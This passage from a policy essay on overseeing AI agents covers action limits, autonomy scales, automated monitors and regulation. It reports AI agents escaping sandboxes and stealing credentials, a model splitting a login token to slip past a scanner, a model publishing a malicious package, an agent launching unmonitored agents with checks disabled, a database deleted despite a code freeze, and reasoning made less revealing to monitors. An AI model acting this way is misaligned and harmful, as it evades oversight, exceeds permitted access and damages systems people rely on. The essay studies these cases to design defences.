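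Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) explain in *Humans in the Loop* why lawmakers keep making this mistake. Lawmakers notice that a machine lacks judgement or compassion, so they add a human to supply it. The paper calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". But a person working with a machine has problems that neither has alone, including automation bias and difficulty taking over suddenly. *Humans in the Loop* recommends regulating the combined system and deciding what the person is there to do. Someone correcting errors needs evidence and time, whereas someone explaining a decision needs to understand the reasons and be able to talk to the family.

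Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. The public should then be able to review the justification. Anthropic's experiment suggests one way to get the evidence. The benefits agency could put a few deliberately wrong recommendations among the 400 and count how many the official catches. If she catches 14% of them, the agency should not call her review a safeguard, and it should give her fewer cases or fix the software.

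### Where human judgement still helps

Human review can still be useful, despite the critics' arguments, for decisions that are rare, allow hours or days for thought, and matter enough to justify the effort. A hospital, for example, may need to decide once a month whether an AI agent can change its ventilator control software. With no backlog of requests, two engineers can spend a morning on the decision, test the change on a spare machine, and refuse it if necessary. Anthropic makes automatic checks the default but still recommends that people manually review an agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

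Rarity alone does not make human review useful, though. The double jumps in Mackworth's experiment were rare, and people missed them because they were buried in a long stream of ordinary movements. The ventilator decision, by contrast, reaches the engineers separately, and they know in advance that it is important. Dissanayake's participants likewise did much better when a failed check directed them to the faulty code. A hospital that wants useful human review therefore needs a dependable way to pick out the few cases that deserve it.

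People can also decide what a system may do before it starts. Yan tested a simple version of this with 35 other participants. Before the simulated day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They received about 11 requests, compared with 18 for those asked to approve each action, but they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60%.

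The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most of the actions back to them for approval during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead were allowed automatically by an "allow" rule. The "never" rules, however, blocked all 31 of the unnecessary actions they covered, without anyone having to pay attention at the time. The study is limited because the participants had no real money or messages at stake and Yan added some people to this group without random assignment.

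## Limits set before a system acts

The "never" rules in Yan's study held because software applied them whether or not the user was paying attention. An organisation can do the same with an AI agent on a larger scale. Its staff decide in advance what the agent may do, software enforces their decision, and people check some of the results afterwards. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, government officials describe this as a person "setting the goal and the boundaries rather than directing each step".

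To set limits in advance, the hospital's head of security has to decide how much harm it would do to isolate any staff laptop by mistake, and how many such mistakes the hospital could tolerate in an hour. This differs from the analyst's decision, which was whether one particular laptop was infected. The head of security can take a week and consult the doctors, but she is judging cases that have not happened yet.

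Some agencies may have little choice but to let AI systems act without a human in the loop. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that assessment from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. Jennifer Franks of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, argues in MeriTalk's *With Agentic AI, Agencies Ask, ‘Can It, Should It, May It?’* that an agent's autonomy should correspond to the consequences of its actions, which suggests a way to decide where people can step back.

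### The parts of an action envelope

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, describes an action envelope, which contains the actions a machine may take immediately and people audit later. Any action outside the envelope requires approval first, and if it cannot wait for approval, the machine may not take it.

An envelope starts with a list of permitted actions, which is safer than a list of prohibited ones because nobody can think of every harmful thing an agent might try. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires.

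The envelope also has to limit which data and systems the agent can reach. An agent that works under an employee's login can usually do everything the employee can, even if she wants help with only one task. Amy Gleason, who runs the US DOGE Service, a federal technology unit, raises this problem in MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* proposes giving each agent its own identity and limiting its access to a particular task, resource and period. An agent that summarises purchasing documents could then read one set of files but not change them. The logs would also show whether the employee or the agent had opened a file.

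Caps limit how much damage the agent can do before anyone notices:

most wrong actions possible = hourly cap × hours until someone stops the agent

If the hospital's agent is limited to isolating 20 laptops an hour and staff would notice a fault within two hours, it can wrongly isolate at most 40. Without a cap, it could isolate thousands in a few minutes. Spending needs a cap on the total as well as on each purchase, because an agent limited to $100 per purchase could still spend $100,000 by making 1,000 purchases. For similar reasons, trading firms cap automated orders, and armed forces can confine a weapon to a set area and period.

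Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to systems, should expire. More than eleven hours passed between the theft of Hugging Face's credentials and the first command that OpenAI's agents ran on its machines. A credential that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, although the agents might have stolen a new one.

The rules must cover what happens when the agent reaches a limit. It can refuse the action, wait until the limit no longer applies, or ask a person. If it asks, the rules must also cover what happens if nobody answers.

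Software has to enforce these limits, as the case of the researcher's inbox showed. Ghanem describes a similar incident from 2025, when a coding agent deleted a live database even though its users had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. The users recovered the data from a snapshot. The vendor then separated test data from live data, improved recovery and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. IMDA likewise prefers access controls that block an agent from using a tool to written instructions not to use it.

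### A hospital's envelope at work

Suppose the hospital turns its security software into a network-defence agent, which can investigate an attack and respond to it. The head of security might write these rules:

| Action | What the agent may do | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic to a suspicious address | Block it at once, for one hour | It asks the analyst before extending the block |
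| Isolate a staff laptop | Isolate it at once, up to 20 an hour | It calls the analyst and waits |
| Shut down a hospital service | Recommend it | It asks two named people. If nobody answers, the service stays on |
| Delete records | Nothing | It refuses, and its account has no permission to delete |

At three in the morning, a laptop in radiology starts sending files to an unknown address. The agent blocks the address and isolates the laptop within a second. It finds the same malicious program on four other laptops and isolates those too. Nobody has approved these actions, but the analyst can review all five cases before the day shift starts and reconnect any laptop the agent isolated by mistake.

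Ten minutes later, the agent finds signs of the program on the server that runs the pharmacy system. Shutting down the server might save it, but nurses use the pharmacy system to check doses. The agent calls the analyst, who understands the attack, and the night manager, who knows which patients depend on the system. If neither answers within five minutes, it calls their deputies, and the pharmacy system keeps running in the meantime. The ransomware might spread because of this rule. The head of security accepted that risk when she wrote the rule, because she thought suddenly losing the dose records would be more dangerous.

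The agent also finds an infected file among the patient records. It cannot delete the file, so it reports the file to a person. The hospital loses little by waiting for that person to decide, since deletion is rarely urgent once the infected machines are off the network. A mistaken deletion could destroy something a doctor needs.

### Why reversibility is the usual dividing line

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important test of whether a machine may act alone, because it "converts an error into a cost". If the analyst can reconnect a laptop in two minutes, isolating it by mistake causes only a short interruption. Reversibility also lengthens the time budget for human review, since someone who reviews a 3 a.m. isolation at 7 a.m. can still undo it.

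Four other properties matter in Ghanem's scheme:

- how severe the harm would be
- whether the decision must come faster than a competent person could review it
- whether an independent check can tell if the action is right
- whether an attacker could influence the agent's information

An attacker who knew the hospital's rules might fake signs of infection to make the agent cut off healthy laptops, for example.

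Under these criteria, an agent may block an internet address by itself if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a live machine by itself only if the organisation has a tested, automatic way to restore the machine. Otherwise a person must approve the action. The hospital would therefore need to practise reconnecting laptops before letting the agent isolate them by itself.

Ghanem's definition of the envelope covers only actions that an organisation can reverse in a tolerable time, but the rules for assigning levels also let a machine take an irreversible action if there is no time for human review and a good independent check exists. If that check fails, nobody can repair the result. The paper reports no new experiment. It also leaves the thresholds for "low" and "high" to each organisation, so two hospitals could apply the same rules and permit quite different actions.

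Undoing an action does not always undo its effects. Reconnecting a laptop restores the network connection, but a doctor may have been unable to see a patient's allergies for those two minutes. In a harder case from IMDA's framework, the automation company Dayos regards access requests as fully reversible, so it lets its agent handle them without an engineer. If the agent wrongly gives someone access to salary files, Dayos can withdraw the access, but that person may already have read them.

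Engineers can sometimes make an action reversible by changing the system around it. An email program could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them, and a file server could keep deleted files for a month. When an action cannot be fully undone, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for federal departments, recommends previews, human approval and ways to correct the result. It also recommends a legal review to identify cases where a department should not use an agent.

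### Four ways to grade autonomy

Ghanem grades each action separately. Most published schemes instead assign a level to a whole system, as the car industry does with driving automation. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the driving levels as proof that such a scale can support regulation, and adopts a scale for agents from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Governments and commentators have proposed other scales, including the consultant Gleb Tsipursky's three-step "authority ladder" in *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* (FedScoop).

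| Scheme | Levels | What raises a system to the next level | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Five, from a user who directs all the work to one who only observes | The user is less involved | The developer, though an outside body could certify a maximum |
| IMDA, Singapore | Four degrees of human involvement | Fewer steps need approval | The organisation that uses the agent |
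| Government of Canada | Four, from suggesting a meeting time to rescheduling the meeting unaided | The agent acts on delegated permission, then also responds to changes by itself | The department, with a named person accountable |
| FedScoop's authority ladder | Three: advice, reversible actions, consequential actions | The agent can reach or change more | Contracting officers and agencies' chief information officers |

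Because developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, Feng and colleagues propose that a government body, non-profit or company issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below a given level of autonomy, and the certifier would run its own tests. The developer would need to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new setting.

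Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026, as its digital ministry (MDDI) announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law explains in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* that compliance is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) separates an agent's autonomy from its action space, the range of actions available to it. It recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

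Canada's guide uses a meeting as an example to explain its four levels but gives no formal test for moving between them. Its rule for individual actions is more useful. An agent should have read-only access by default, and a person should confirm any action that changes a system unless the action is likely to have little impact and is trivial to undo. Departments can widen permissions as they gain experience. If the agent's accountable owner leaves, the department should pause the agent, deactivate it or formally assign it to someone else.

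Tsipursky's ladder sets the most explicit conditions for giving an agent more authority. An agent that takes reversible actions would need short-lived credentials, narrow access, full logs and clear approval thresholds. Before an agent could run code on live systems or change important records, the agency would need an independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring and a tested incident plan. Suppliers would provide an "authority statement" listing what the agent can access and what it can do without approval. This is one consultant's proposal, which agencies have no duty to follow, but a government could write it into purchase contracts without a new law.

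The schemes can rank the same agent very differently because they measure different things. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and can do almost no harm. At the level below full autonomy, a user approves consequential actions, but this may offer little protection if she approves them as readily as Anthropic's testers did. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent needing only a simple approval may be about as risky as one needing none.

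The hospital's agent blocks traffic by itself, asks before shutting down a service and cannot delete records, so it operates at three different levels. A buyer who knew only its overall level would not know which actions it could take alone. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) partly avoids this problem by defining permission to act separately from how independently an agent may act.

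Dayos goes further and grades types of request instead of agents. It scores them by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of the company's IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection later. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. These are the company's own figures, and IMDA's account gives no error rates, so they show that such a division is workable but not how safe it is.

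### How limits can fail

Actions that are harmless one at a time can add up to serious harm. The hospital can easily reconnect one laptop, but if the agent isolates all 12 in the emergency department within a minute, patients may suffer before anyone reconnects the laptops. IMDA warns of a similar effect in supply chains, where one invented stock figure can lead an agent to place a series of wrong orders.

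Limits on totals can prevent some of this. The hospital could allow no more than three isolations per ward, or count several agents' purchases against one budget. Otherwise, 100 agents with a daily limit of $500 each could spend $50,000 a day. Someone still has to foresee which totals matter, and some actions cannot be undone. For example, an agent with read-only access to 50,000 patient records could disclose them if it can also send messages.

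Permissions also tend to widen because an agent works well for months, people tire of its requests, and each extra permission looks small. Ghanem would require a person to approve any wider envelope and would record who approved it. Expiry dates also help, because the agent loses a permission unless someone renews it, but people may renew permissions as carelessly as they click "Always Allow".

A good record is limited evidence for widening an agent's permissions. If an agent has isolated 1,000 laptops without a mistake, and the cases are independent, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. The hospital might accept that rate for laptops but not for ventilators. The record is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle ventilators, because it has never handled one.

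Some agents have gone beyond their authorised scope. Software confined OpenAI's agents to a test environment, but it had weaknesses that the agents could exploit, and they escaped. Canada's guide gives the example of an agent that should only draft replies to the public. Some reply actions in its ticketing system also close the case, so the agent closes cases that staff have not finished.

The department can largely fix the ticketing problem by removing the agent's power to change a case's status, pausing the agent automatically if it tries, and giving staff a tested way to reopen cases. An agent that searches for weaknesses is much harder to contain. The Government of Canada advises departments to assume that an agent, its tools or its credentials may eventually be compromised, and to design the system so that it fails safely. Narrow access and short-lived credentials reduce what an escaped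 agent can reach, but they do not guarantee that it will not escape.

Tight limits can also make an agent much less useful. If ransomware reached 200 laptops in an hour, the hospital's agent would isolate 20 and leave 180 connected until the analyst raised the cap. A cap that contains a faulty agent may therefore be too low to stop an attack. The hospital could set a higher cap for confirmed infections than for suspected ones, but the agent or another program would have to tell them apart.

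Ghanem replies that organisations should widen the envelope for actions that are reversible and easy to check, and keep people involved in the rest. In a 2025 contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws under rules that banned human help. Having people approve every step would have slowed the systems down. Ghanem also hypothesises that auditing a sample of actions inside a good envelope will catch more errors than approving large numbers of actions one by one, but says this still needs testing.

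This reply works best for tasks that people can describe in advance. Gleason had spent months trying to recover wrongly withheld taxes from the District of Columbia when she gave the job to an agent. It found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, asked her for one, uploaded it and followed up by phone. She did not yet know whether she would get the refund. The agent was useful partly because it worked out what to do next, and a list of permitted actions written beforehand might well have left out the phone call. For general-purpose assistants like this, nobody has shown how to set narrow limits without losing much of the benefit.

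### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Some researchers argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, a view that Feng and colleagues report but do not entirely share. At the highest level of autonomy on their scale, the user can read the agent's logs and switch it off but cannot correct it. Small errors can accumulate over many steps before the user notices.

Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think the agents might be justified when the work is so complex that human intervention would make the result worse, or when the agent operates in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world. Complexity is the weaker justification, because a user who cannot follow the work also cannot tell when to switch the agent off. A closed environment is a better one, but OpenAI's tests were supposed to take place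 in one. A developer who relies on isolation should first have to show that the agent cannot break out.

Ghanem would allow a machine to act without live supervision if its mistakes can be undone quickly and automatically, the possible harm is low, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence over the machine. Removing duplicate security alerts is one such task. A named person would still choose the task and answer for the results.

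Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "fully autonomous". On one scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, the term applies only to a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control. The survey notes that no fully autonomous agents are yet in operation. A government could prohibit such systems and still let a hospital's software remove duplicate alerts all night without human approval.

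## Automated monitoring: machines that check other machines

An agent can do harm even when it stays within limits set in advance. The hospital's agent is allowed to isolate 20 laptops an hour, but that cap does not ensure that it picks the infected ones. An automated monitor can catch some of these mistakes. It is software, often itself an AI model, that checks another system's actions and flags or blocks some of them. Because it works at machine speed, it can check every action. Doing this with human reviewers for Anthropic's 30,000 agents would have taken 15,000 people at a time.

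### How a monitor handles an action

A monitoring pipeline usually has five steps:

1. Record the action. Software that the agent cannot alter stores what the agent is about to do or has just done, with the time and the instruction it was following.
2. Apply fixed rules. Ordinary code lets through actions that can do little harm and refuses those that the organisation never permits.
3. Score the rest. An AI model estimates whether each remaining action is harmful or unauthorised.
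4. Allow, block or escalate. Most actions go ahead, the clearly dangerous ones do not, and a person decides the doubtful cases.
5. Keep the record. The log includes the monitor's verdict and any human decision, so that investigators can later find out what went wrong.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such pipeline, the automatic check that now replaces most permission requests in the company's coding agent. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated versions of the code), and the agent prepares to delete them from a shared server. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit the project without checks, but a deletion like this goes to a model for review. The model first answers only yes or no, and Anthropic has tuned it to block when in doubt. If the first answer is to block, the model assesses the action again, reasoning step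 by step. It would block this deletion, because nobody could undo it and the programmer may have meant only the versions on her own computer.

The agent then receives the reason for the block and can look for a safer approach. Auto mode involves the programmer only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the agent's run if nobody is available. A mistaken block therefore usually requires one more attempt by the agent and none of the programmer's time.

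### Checking before or after the action

Auto mode checks actions before they take effect, which can prevent harm but delays the agent. If each check takes a second, an agent that performs 60 actions an hour loses a minute. A programmer would hardly notice that delay, but software that balances an electricity grid must act within milliseconds, so only simple fixed rules are fast enough to check it.

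The alternative is offline monitoring, which GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes as reviewing actions after agents have carried them out. AI models read the transcripts and flag suspicious activity, which people then examine. The monitor does not slow the agent, and it can analyze actions for longer and consider many together, but the harm may already have happened.

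OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word that the model produces). The detectors pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

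An hour would have been enough to stop OpenAI's agents before they gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face, which took them almost 13 hours, but not before they shared the stolen credentials, which took 26 minutes. The rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, but it would not help if they were confidently wrong, as OpenAI's responders were on 27 June.

A monitor also needs to look at more than one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work for days and that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its command because it contained a login token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the complete token never passed through the scanner. Each step could look acceptable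 on its own, but the sequence was plainly an attempt to get around the scanner. OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it for the user to review.

Detecting an action quickly may not be enough to undo its effects. The same model was told to post its results only to an internal chat. Instead, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other people working on the problem had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

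### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that an organisation's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. That gives:

harmful actions: 100, of which the monitor catches 90 and misses 10

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.5% ≈ 5,000

share of alerts that are real: 90 / (90 + 5,000) ≈ 1.8%

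If a person needs five minutes for each alert, reviewing the alerts takes about 424 hours a day, a full shift for 53 people. The monitor is fairly accurate, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time, which encourages approval fatigue. A similar problem has occurred at Anthropic, where automated monitors look for faults in the tasks used to train models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

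The table shows how some changes would affect the example. The rates for auto mode come from Anthropic's tests, and the others are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught, out of 100 | False alarms a day | Human work a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 90 | 5,000 | 424 hours |
| Higher threshold, which catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.05% | 70 | 500 | 48 hours |
| Fixed rules exempt 90% of actions from scoring | 90 at most | 500 | 49 hours |
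| Auto mode's quick yes-or-no check alone | 93 | 85,000 | 7,090 hours |
| Auto mode's quick check plus the slower assessment | 83 | 4,000 | 340 hours |

A higher threshold saves nearly 90% of the work but lets 20 more harmful actions through every day. Exempting low-risk actions looks much better, but only if none of them are harmful. The false-alarm rate among the remaining actions may also rise, since the exempt actions are probably the easiest to recognise as harmless. Anthropic has had to limit such exemptions. Many users had set rules that let the coding agent run any Python program without asking. Auto mode ignores those rules because a Python program can do almost anything.

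In this example, auto mode's slower assessment removes about 81,000 false alarms a day but misses ten more harmful actions. People would not have to deal with most of the remaining 4,000 false alarms, because the agent would try something else when blocked. But the organisation then depends on the agent not to look for a way around the block.

A better monitor can reduce both kinds of error. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented examples of agent misbehaviour, and Anthropic responded by giving the monitor more information, such as whether the code was going to a public or private repository. The monitor's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, including attacks Anthropic had not seen. But better monitoring can require a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its newer system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

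### What the published error rates measure

Anthropic has published more error rates than OpenAI, and the rates vary widely by test. Auto mode missed 17% of real cases in which the company's own agents overstepped their instructions, 6% of simulated data thefts and 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The 17% is the most relevant to ordinary use, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

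A stress test produced a far worse result. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account, auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so it is weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in normal work. Some of the unauthorised actions were of kinds that auto mode does not score, but it missed 70% of those it was supposed to score.

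Anthropic's review of its own misses helps explain this. In most of them, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A programmer who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Auto mode seems to be better at recognising dangerous commands than at working out what the user wanted.

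Some impressive results are weak evidence that the monitor itself works. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only about 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there was almost nothing left for the monitor to catch.

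OpenAI tested its session monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity, but it gives no rates. One of the misses was a command that would have shut down every program the model could stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI may be right that little was at stake, but the chance timeout should not count in the monitor's favour.

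### What the monitors do not cover

A monitor's error rate applies only to the agents connected to it. Until this summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its main training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Since August, it has also required monitoring of all internal tool use by GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. It extended monitoring to customers' tool use when it released the model in September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

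Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Since July it has added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents.

Agents can also go unmonitored by accident. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's August risk report in which outdated instructions led an agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. The new agents were also outside the monitoring system, and staff discovered them because one deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

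When there are many records, it is hard to notice what a search has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents. Anthropic reported in September that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. After discovering the omission, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. At five minutes per transcript, one person would have needed about 370 years of full-time work to review the 9.2 million. Anthropic had little alternative to using its own model, but if that model shared a fault with the models under investigation, the fault could have affected the result.

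### When the monitor reads the model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that reading this text can be far more effective than watching only what the model does. For example, an agent that copies a file may be making a backup or stealing data, and its reasoning may show which.

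But the reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as the Claude incidents show. The test instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store that most Python software comes from. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but 15 systems had installed it. Anthropic later ran several monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents it found, to see which monitors would have caught them.

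| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% | Flagged about 50% | Flagged the incident |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% | Not reported | Flagged nothing |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary, and the offline monitor treated this as a reason to permit the attack. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the same actions. By contrast, the monitor flagged the research model's incident only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. Its commands looked much like ordinary test activity.

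So neither showing the monitor the reasoning nor hiding it would have caught both incidents. A developer could run the monitor both ways and investigate any alert from either, though this would take more computing power and produce more false alarms. Anthropic says its new blocking monitor reliably catches these escapes, but the company built it after the incidents and with such behaviour in mind.

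GPT-6 Astra poses a different problem because its reasoning reveals less to a monitor. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's technical documentation, which describes this as a "substantial decrease". The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and the company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

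OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, less revealing reasoning would also lower the count. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to examine models that do not depend on the chain of thought.

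### Who checks the monitor

An AI monitor may have the same weaknesses as the model it checks. Suppose the organisation with a million daily actions adds a second monitor that also misses 10% of harmful actions. Together, the two will miss only one of the 100 harmful actions if their mistakes are unrelated, but still ten if they make exactly the same mistakes. The organisation pays for both monitors either way, and unrelated mistakes also nearly double the number of false alarms.

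Developers can reduce the overlap by using models from different companies or by giving the monitors different information. Auto mode's monitor is itself a Claude model, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from it so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. Fixed rules also help because no argument can change them. They have weaknesses too, as the split login token showed, but a monitor that read the session could have caught that trick because the model had openly explained what it was doing.

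Adding a human check helps less than might be expected. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those, so a human check on everything auto mode allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the commands the software missed were also harder for people to recognise.

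Regular drills with planted attacks, like the wrong recommendations planted among the benefits official's cases, can test the monitor and the human reviewers together. GovAI, which studies AI policy, points out that developers' published tests usually stop too early in the process. Anthropic reports how often its offline monitor flags planted transcripts, but not how many of those pass the later filters and reach a person. If the monitor flags 90% of the planted transcripts, the filters keep 80% of those and reviewers escalate 70% of what they receive, the whole process catches only about half. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

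Outside auditors can design harder drills, as Apollo Research did with attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate the Claude incidents, with access to transcripts from other periods and to employees, who may share confidential information. Such an audit gives better evidence than a company's own report, but it covers one period and requires the company's consent.

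A monitor may still detect harm without preventing it, so an organisation has to decide which actions should wait until the monitor has checked them. Whether an action can be reversed is again a sensible test. The hospital could let its agent isolate a laptop and check the decision afterwards, but make the agent wait for the check before sending any patient data outside the hospital.

### What a state could require

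The most basic requirement a law or purchase contract could impose on organisations is a log of every action by which an agent changes something, spends money or sends out information, together with the instruction it was following, the monitor's assessment and any human decision. The agent must not be able to edit the log or start other agents whose actions are not logged. A hospital's log would contain patient data, so the same rules would have to limit who can read it and how long the hospital keeps it.

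A state could also make developers and large users test their monitors and report the results. GovAI recommends that companies report four figures, which a regulator could make compulsory:

- the share of agents' output that they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection

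GovAI also recommends that companies make the planted attacks resemble real ones. Otherwise, the share that reaches reviewers and the share that reviewers escalate are poor evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a real attack.

A legal minimum detection rate would need to come with a limit on false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything catches 100% of attacks. The test would also need enough cases. A monitor that catches 90 of 100 planted attacks could have a true detection rate from about 83% to 94%, whereas catching 900 of 1,000 would narrow the range to about 88% to 92%. Developers could still pass by choosing easy attacks, so someone else should choose them, perhaps the state's own AI testers. A result should expire when the agent or the monitor changes substantially, because a new version can be harder to monitor. Astra's reasoning, for example, is harder to monitor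 than its predecessor's.

Regulators would need access to the logs and test results behind the published figures, which is more than authorities normally examine when they check products on the market. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that supervision after the event does not manage risk effectively when AI acts autonomously, and that regulators will have to take an active part. A regulator could do so by running unannounced drills, but it would have to keep the details secret because a list of the attacks that a monitor misses would help attackers.

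Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, also warn that no single company in the AI supply chain knows the whole system. The hospital knows what its agent is for, the supplier knows how it adapted the model, and the model's developer knows how the model tends to fail. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI but extend regulation to the others. If only the hospital had a duty to monitor, it might not be able to get the records it needed from its suppliers.

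Only developers can keep a model's reasoning readable, and competition may discourage them from trying. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs data through the same parts of a model repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A government could support such a standard and, in the meantime, buy only models whose developers publish the results of monitorability tests.

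Monitoring duties should depend on what an agent can do. Monitoring that raises computing costs by 20% may be reasonable for an agent that can attack computer networks, but a small firm whose agent only drafts letters would gain little from it. A log and a monthly check of a few dozen letters may be enough for that firm.

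## Automatic stops and emergency shutdown

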